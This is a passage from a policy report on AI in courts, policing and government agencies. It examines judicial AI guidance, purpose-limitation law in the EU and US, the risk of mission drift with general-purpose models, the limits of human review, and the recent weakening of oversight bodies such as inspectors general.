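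Private arbitration has gone further. Businesses often agree to have an arbitrator settle their disputes instead of a court, and Volokh suggested testing AI judges in arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes binding. Posner expects AI to take hold in private adjudication before it does in the courts.

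An arbitrator only has to settle a dispute between parties who agreed to the method, and those parties may only want a fast and consistent answer. Public courts also develop the law that everyone else relies on. The case for AI arbitration is weaker when the agreement is a clause in an employment contract or a phone company's terms, which the worker or customer had no real chance to refuse.

### What judges use it for

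*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges by email, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used an AI tool for their work at least once, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Judges and their staff used it mostly for legal research. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* adds that about a third of the judges allowed or encouraged staff to use AI, 20% banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it.

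With 112 replies, the 22.4% figure could be off by about eight percentage points either way, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The National Center for State Courts surveyed judges it had identified as early adopters. These judges found AI most useful for administrative work such as drafting speeches, though some used it to summarise long filings or draft written work, according to Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. So far most judges appear to use AI for supporting tasks rather than to decide cases.

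In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on other grounds, but he wrote a separate opinion to disclose this. He proposed that judges treat a model's answer as one piece of evidence among several about what ordinary words mean. A judge who did this regularly would let the model influence how the law is interpreted, even while making every decision personally.

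### Withdrawn rulings and new guidance

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained invented quotations, and Wingate's order named parties who had nothing to do with the case. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to both judges in October. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate replied that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts were issued before their usual checks, and both tightened their procedures.

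The federal courts had already begun work on rules. An AI task force wrote interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent to courts on 31 July 2025. The news site FedScoop reported that the guidance permits the use of AI and covers security and the buying of tools. The office told Grassley that the guidance warns judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases to AI, urges particular caution on new legal questions, and tells users to check everything an AI produces. Individual courts set their own detailed policies.

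Other courts have issued similar rules. According to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*, New York's policy of October 2025 covers all judges and court staff, even when they do court work on their own devices, and allows AI to support human judgement but never replace it. Canada's guidelines forbid judges to delegate their decision-making authority, and Brazil's leave responsibility for the final decision with the judge, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. The senior judges of England and Wales first issued guidance in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. The guidance holds judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It accepts AI for summaries and administrative work, but advises against relying on it for legal analysis or for legal research that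 the judge cannot check.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reviewed a Texas election law case in which the trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had heard about 80 witnesses and received nearly 1,000 exhibits. Rodriguez, who also co-wrote the federal survey, had told *The Wall Street Journal* that he used AI to help with a Texas election case, but the appeals judges were not sure it was the same one. They quoted Grassley's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment," according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

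These rules mostly protect accuracy and confidentiality. They also require a human to make the decision, which is partly in line with Kerr's view that the process matters. But they barely address what the human is meant to contribute. A judge can follow the guidance by reading a persuasive AI draft, checking every citation and signing it, even if the judge would have reached a different result without the draft.

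Accuracy checks also miss omissions. Suppose a clerk asks a model to summarise 5,000 pages of testimony before a sentencing. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out a neighbour's account of how the defendant cared for a dying parent, because no legal issue depended on it. The clerk checks the summary and finds no mistakes, so the judge never learns of the one fact that might have justified a lighter sentence.

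*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* argues that no automated system can be equivalent to the one it replaces, so courts should work out what will change and choose those changes deliberately. Courts could start by recording how often judges reject the outcome in an AI-assisted draft, and how often they depart from the usual sentence before and after they adopt the tool. If departures fell from one case in five to one in twenty, someone with authority could ask whether the courts wanted that change. Such a count would be difficult to begin at present because the guidance for England and Wales does not generally require judges to disclose that they used AI to prepare a judgment.

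## Rules that tie AI to a stated purpose, and who enforces them

Courts' guidance to judges requires a human to make the decision but sets few limits on what the AI is for. The main legal device against mission drift is for a legislature or regulator to write down what data or a system is for, bar other uses, and require fresh approval for any new use. Institutions can still change their purposes, but somebody has to propose the change to a body that can refuse. The European Union has written such rules into its law on police data and on AI. The United States relies more on published lists of uses, rules that agencies apply to themselves, and city ordinances.

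### Police data in Europe

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), police may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it in ways incompatible with them. They can reuse it for another policing purpose if the law authorises that use and it is necessary and proportionate. Using it for something other than policing also needs authorisation in law, so a force could not let the local tax office search its licence-plate records without a law that allows it. The protection depends on how narrowly a parliament defines the purposes. If a statute lets police keep data "to prevent crime", almost any later police use will fit.

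Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has set a more exact test. Police may reuse data freely only if the same authority does so for the same task and to protect the same interests. Otherwise they must show that the data gives a specific lead on a comparably serious crime or danger, one for which they could lawfully have collected the data again. Suppose officers tap a kidnapper's phone and overhear one conversation about a planned armed robbery and another about a stolen bicycle. They may follow up the robbery, because they could have obtained a tap to prevent it, but not the bicycle theft, because nobody would have approved a tap for that. In its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), the court added that police must in principle delete data when the case for which they collected it ends.

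The Federal Constitutional Court has also explained why such limits may not be enough for AI. Police in Hesse were using hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's Gotham software, thousands of times a year to link previously separate databases. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court found the state laws behind such analysis unconstitutional. It reasoned that linking records can produce knowledge about a person that none of the records contained, and can come close to a full profile. Purpose limitation controls how each record is reused, but not necessarily what police learn from combining them.

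The judges therefore tied the strictness of the rules to what the software may do. If a law restricts the data and methods so tightly that officers learn only what they could have found more slowly by hand, purpose limitation alone may be enough. If it allows open-ended analysis, including self-learning systems, police may use it only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. This distinction is close to the one between doing an old job faster and taking on a new one. The judges also assessed what the laws permitted rather than what the software could do at the time, so the state governments could not defend a broad power by pointing out that the technology did not exist yet.

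The court struck down Hamburg's law, which police had never used, and let Hesse keep its law until September 2023 under restrictions. Officers had to explain in writing why each analysis met the conditions. According to GFF, the civil liberties group that brought the case, the judges asked at the hearing whether software that pools so much data can comply with purpose limitation at all. GFF has two more complaints pending, against rules in Bavaria and Hesse. A constitutional court can block a new purpose more firmly than almost any other body, but it acts only when someone complains, usually after the police have adopted it.

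### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties rules to the stated purpose of the software itself. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for police, border guards and courts. Whether a tool is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose". Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider states this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

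A buyer that uses an AI system outside its stated purpose can take on the provider's duties. Suppose a police force buys a chatbot to draft letters, and officers start using it to judge how reliable evidence is, which is a high-risk use. The force must then do the risk management, testing and documentation that the law requires of the provider of a high-risk system. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must help by handing over documents, known failures and technical access, unless it clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. If the chatbot company puts that statement in its terms, the police force would have the duties without the information it needs to meet them.

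The scheme works better for a tool with one use than for a tool with thousands. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be harder to discern. The officers with the chatbot may not realise that they have changed its purpose, because they have only typed a different question.

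Most of these rules are not yet in force. The high-risk duties for police and court systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already on the market by then don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, though DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Police forces therefore have a reason to buy early, since a force that buys an existing product in November 2027 might have more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it.

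### Banned predictions and national security

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One of them covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. The ban can extend to a private company that does such analysis for the police, according to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

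The word "solely" leaves much crime prediction lawful. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, forecasts about places fall outside the ban, so a European force could still use something like PredPol. Police may also use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. The Commission's non-binding guidelines require any additional factor to be real, substantial and meaningful, so that forces cannot escape the ban by adding a token one. Chicago's list would be a hard case because it used arrest records, which are facts of a kind, but scored hundreds of thousands of people without linking them to any particular crime.

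Predictions outside the ban count as high-risk. The Dutch probation service recently used one such tool, OxRec, about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. The high-risk duties had not yet begun, but older rules were enough to catch the tool's problems once someone investigated.

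The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that this conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which had confined such exceptions to activities that governments carry out without private companies. The court separates national security from ordinary public security by how serious and immediate the threat is, and no developer can know that when putting a product on the market. If an intelligence service and a police force use the same system, it must comply with the Act, so a supplier may have to build two versions. Vogiatzoglou therefore expects the exclusion to be less useful than governments hope. But the exclusion also gives an agency that does both intelligence and police work an incentive to describe its work as national security. The FBI's searches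 of foreign intelligence suggest how easily one kind of work becomes the other.

### Federal inventories and high-impact uses

The closest American equivalent to purpose limitation is the Privacy Act of 1974. It lets a federal agency share records about people for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, but the agency writes its own list of routine uses and publishes it in a notice.

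An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with lists had included incomplete or inaccurate data. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish lists, so the Maven Smart System and any AI the NSA uses are left out.

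Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that states its purpose and expected benefit. The agency must also monitor the results, train the operators and give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool. Each agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example because it would seriously impede critical work. The words "principal basis" leave room for agencies to avoid these rules, much as "solely" does in Europe, since an officer who arrests someone after a face match can say that the match was one factor among several.

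In January 2026 Wired used the Department of Homeland Security's inventory to identify the company behind Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration agents use on the street. ICE had listed the app as high-impact and in use, but the impact assessment that the memorandum requires before use was unfinished. ICE could keep using the app because the officials who enforce the memorandum work for the same administration that wanted it.

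### Ordinances on surveillance technology

San Diego approved a network of "smart" streetlights in 2016 to save energy and count traffic. The lights also had cameras, and in 2018 police began using the footage to investigate crimes. In 2020 they used it to investigate crimes at protests over police violence. The council had never voted on police use. After a public campaign, the mayor switched off the cameras, and in 2022 the city passed an ordinance that requires the council to approve surveillance technology and a written policy on its use.

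More than 20 American cities and counties have similar laws, many of them modelled on a draft that the American Civil Liberties Union began promoting in 2016. Typically a department must explain publicly what a device is for, get approval for that use and any new one, and report each year. This is the most direct way to tie a device to a purpose, because elected members vote on the purpose before the purchase. Members don't always vote for caution. In 2023 San Diego's council approved new streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers against the advice of its own privacy board. By this report's definitions, that was an authorised change, whereas the police use of 2018 was drift.

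Cities have also loosened these laws. In March 2024, San Francisco voters decided to let police use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. By the time supervisors vote on the policy, officers may have solved cases with the technology, which would make it harder to prohibit.

The ordinances also depend on officials recognising what they have bought. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that staff sometimes did not realise that technologies on the city's own list relied on algorithms. A council may approve cameras for finding stolen cars, and the supplier may later add a search box that accepts any description of a driver or passenger. Someone in the department then has to ask whether this is a new use that needs another vote.

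| Rule | What it ties to a purpose | Who can refuse a new use |
|---|---|---|
| EU police data directive | Personal data | Legislatures, national data protection authorities, courts |
| EU AI Act | Systems, by the provider's stated purpose | National regulators, once the duties apply |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Each listed use of AI | The agency itself and the White House budget office |
| City ordinances | Surveillance devices and software | Elected councils |

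The Commission's AI Office gained powers over some general-purpose systems in 2026, but national authorities stay in charge of areas such as policing, borders and courts, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

### When a new use costs only a prompt

All these rules depend on somebody being able to notice a new use. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI removes the conditions that made this possible. They write about policing, and about safety rather than purpose limitation, but their argument applies here too.

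Developers of a narrow tool, such as a model that predicts reoffending, must define the task, gather labelled examples and measure errors. This is slow and expensive, so an institution has only a few such tools, and each does something specific enough for a regulator to examine. With a language model, a new use requires only writing a prompt. If each officer in a force of 5,000 tried one new use a month, there would be 60,000 new uses a year, and a reviewer who spent one working day on each would need about 240 years.

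Relins and Birks argue that sorting AI uses by how much is at stake doesn't solve the problem. An incident summary looks like office work until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. Many small uses may together change what a force knows and how it decides, even if no single one is important enough to review. This drift would be hard to spot because nobody would have introduced a system with a new purpose.

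They make four proposals, each building on the one before:

- Rules should distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI, and should treat any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however limited it looks.
- Forces should choose a narrow tool where one is feasible, and document the reason where it is not.
- Forces should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are tested ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.
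- An independent national body should build that evidence, publish it, and have the power to refuse or withdraw permission.

Relins and Birks concede much of the case for adoption. The models could cut paperwork, find patterns in records that forces lack the staff to read, and flag complex risks to children. They accept that police will adopt the technology but want the evidence first, because staff dependence and money already spent make it hard to withdraw a tool later. The pause is the most doubtful of the proposals, because they also write that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under working conditions, which is hard while use is paused. Limited trials, like the one of report-writing software in New Hampshire, would probably resolve this conflict. Waiting also harms victims whose cases nobody has time to read.

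Their argument is much stronger against rules that attach to the tool than against rules that attach to data or decisions. An officer can invent a new use in a minute, but the model still can't search licence-plate records unless someone has connected it to them. A regulator could control those connections, since a police force may have only dozens of them. The German court similarly limits which data police may combine and by what methods. The weakness of this approach is that one connection can serve many purposes. A model that can read plate records to find stolen cars can also use them to find out who visited a clinic.

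*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes setting conditions in advance for ministries, courts and other public bodies. Certain incidents or new capabilities would automatically lead to stricter access, independent review or suspension, and institutions would review their arrangements every three or six months. Nobody has tested the framework. It would suit a technology that changes by software update, but an official would still have to report an incident before it could set off a suspension.

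### Whether people catch the errors

Nearly every rule on government AI relies on a human to review the output. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed tools seem legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight of a tool works before they adopt the tool.

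The wider evidence is mixed. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one of them, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to it.

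Review can work well when the reviewer has something else to check against. European police compare airline passenger data with databases and risk criteria. The EU's Court of Justice noted in 2022 that staff who examined the resulting matches, and could look up the passengers in other records, found at least five out of six to be wrong. Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer of a long AI-written analysis has nothing similar to check against. To find an error, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out again, in which case the AI has saved no time.

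Schmitz and Bryson are more optimistic. They argue that people can verify what a system does without understanding how it works. If it highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a reader can check whether those points are in dispute. But, as with a judge's AI summary, it is easier for the reader to confirm the highlighted points than to notice a missing one. A force could measure omissions by having staff redo a random sample. If they redid 300 of 10,000 summaries and found serious errors in 30, the true error rate would be about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points. Commanders could use that estimate to decide whether to keep the tool, but the check would not protect the people in the other 9,700 summaries.

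### Staff who refuse or leak

In earlier cases, staff often noticed drift before any regulator did. A CIA lawyer's objections led the NSA to reverse itself on drug intercepts in 1973, and Adrian Schoolcraft's recordings exposed how police in Brooklyn downgraded crimes. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that plainclothes soldiers were watching political activity across the United States, and Senate hearings followed. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories, saying it collected intimate details about people with no link to violence.

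Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, attribute an agency's ability to resist extreme policies, even lawful ones, partly to the variety of moral outlooks among its officials. Colleagues who see things differently correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. If an agency gives much of their work to copies of one system, that variety shrinks, and the agency becomes less able to resist such policies.

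*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to whole societies. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens, even if no machine rebels and no official plans it.

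An improper programme is easier to keep secret when fewer people work on it. If each person has a 1% chance each year of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 87% with 200 people and about 10% with ten. SHAMROCK, which very few people knew about, lasted three decades.

But a large staff is a weak safeguard. Many New York officers knew of altered crime reports, but very few spoke publicly while they were serving. Colleagues share habits and fears, so their chances of speaking up are not independent, although the calculation assumes they are. Institutions with large staffs have also done terrible things. The argument that staff act as a check is strongest for work that now requires many people and could soon require almost none, such as reading intercepted messages or choosing targets.

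*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law in serious ways, even when their users order them to. This might stop a flagrant crime, but mission drift usually happens within the law or in its gaps. Governments may also not accept such agents, given how the Pentagon reacted to Anthropic's far more limited restrictions.

Another reply is that AI could make institutions easier to inspect. A system can record every instruction, source and answer, while an official may never write down their reasons for pulling a file. An auditor could then search a year of police prompts for questions about immigration status or protest. Schmitz and Bryson consider this achievable but warn that digital systems do not produce such records, or protect them from alteration, unless someone designs them to. Axon's choice not to keep first drafts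 supports their warning. Someone also has to read the logs where they do exist, as in Washington's police system.

### Inspectors and secret agencies in 2025 and 2026

In the US government, inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within, are responsible for reading such logs. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email with immediate effect. They included Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA.

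Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them because he could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports the inspectors, and several of the inspectors' websites, including some that took tips from whistle-blowers, temporarily went offline.

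Other checks weakened in the same period. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president removed its Democratic members. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. In March the Department of Homeland Security cut almost all the staff of its civil rights office, which handled complaints about ICE. Inspectors' offices still have career staff, and a president may want officials who share his priorities, but an inspector who can be fired overnight has a reason to avoid the subjects that matter most to the White House. City and state inspectors, like those who examined the police in Chicago and Los Angeles, answer to other politicians and were not affected.

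Oversight is hardest in the intelligence agencies and the military. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who worked on the National Security Council staff under President Biden, calls the problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy hides what the agencies do from the public, and the agencies' own staff may be unable to explain how their AI reaches its results. An agency's lawyer may approve an operation without knowing why the system picked a target, and a member of Congress with access to classified information may not know what to ask.

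Deeks has suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, under which the president must personally approve an operation and inform the congressional intelligence committees. A similar statute for the riskiest uses of AI would require a named person to state the purpose and make it harder for an agency to drift into a new one. But the CIA expanded into drone killings under those same rules. The approach could also miss uses that nobody had classed as risky. If an analyst cleared to use a model to translate intercepts began asking it which speakers were worth watching, the president would have no new programme to approve, and the committees would receive no notice.
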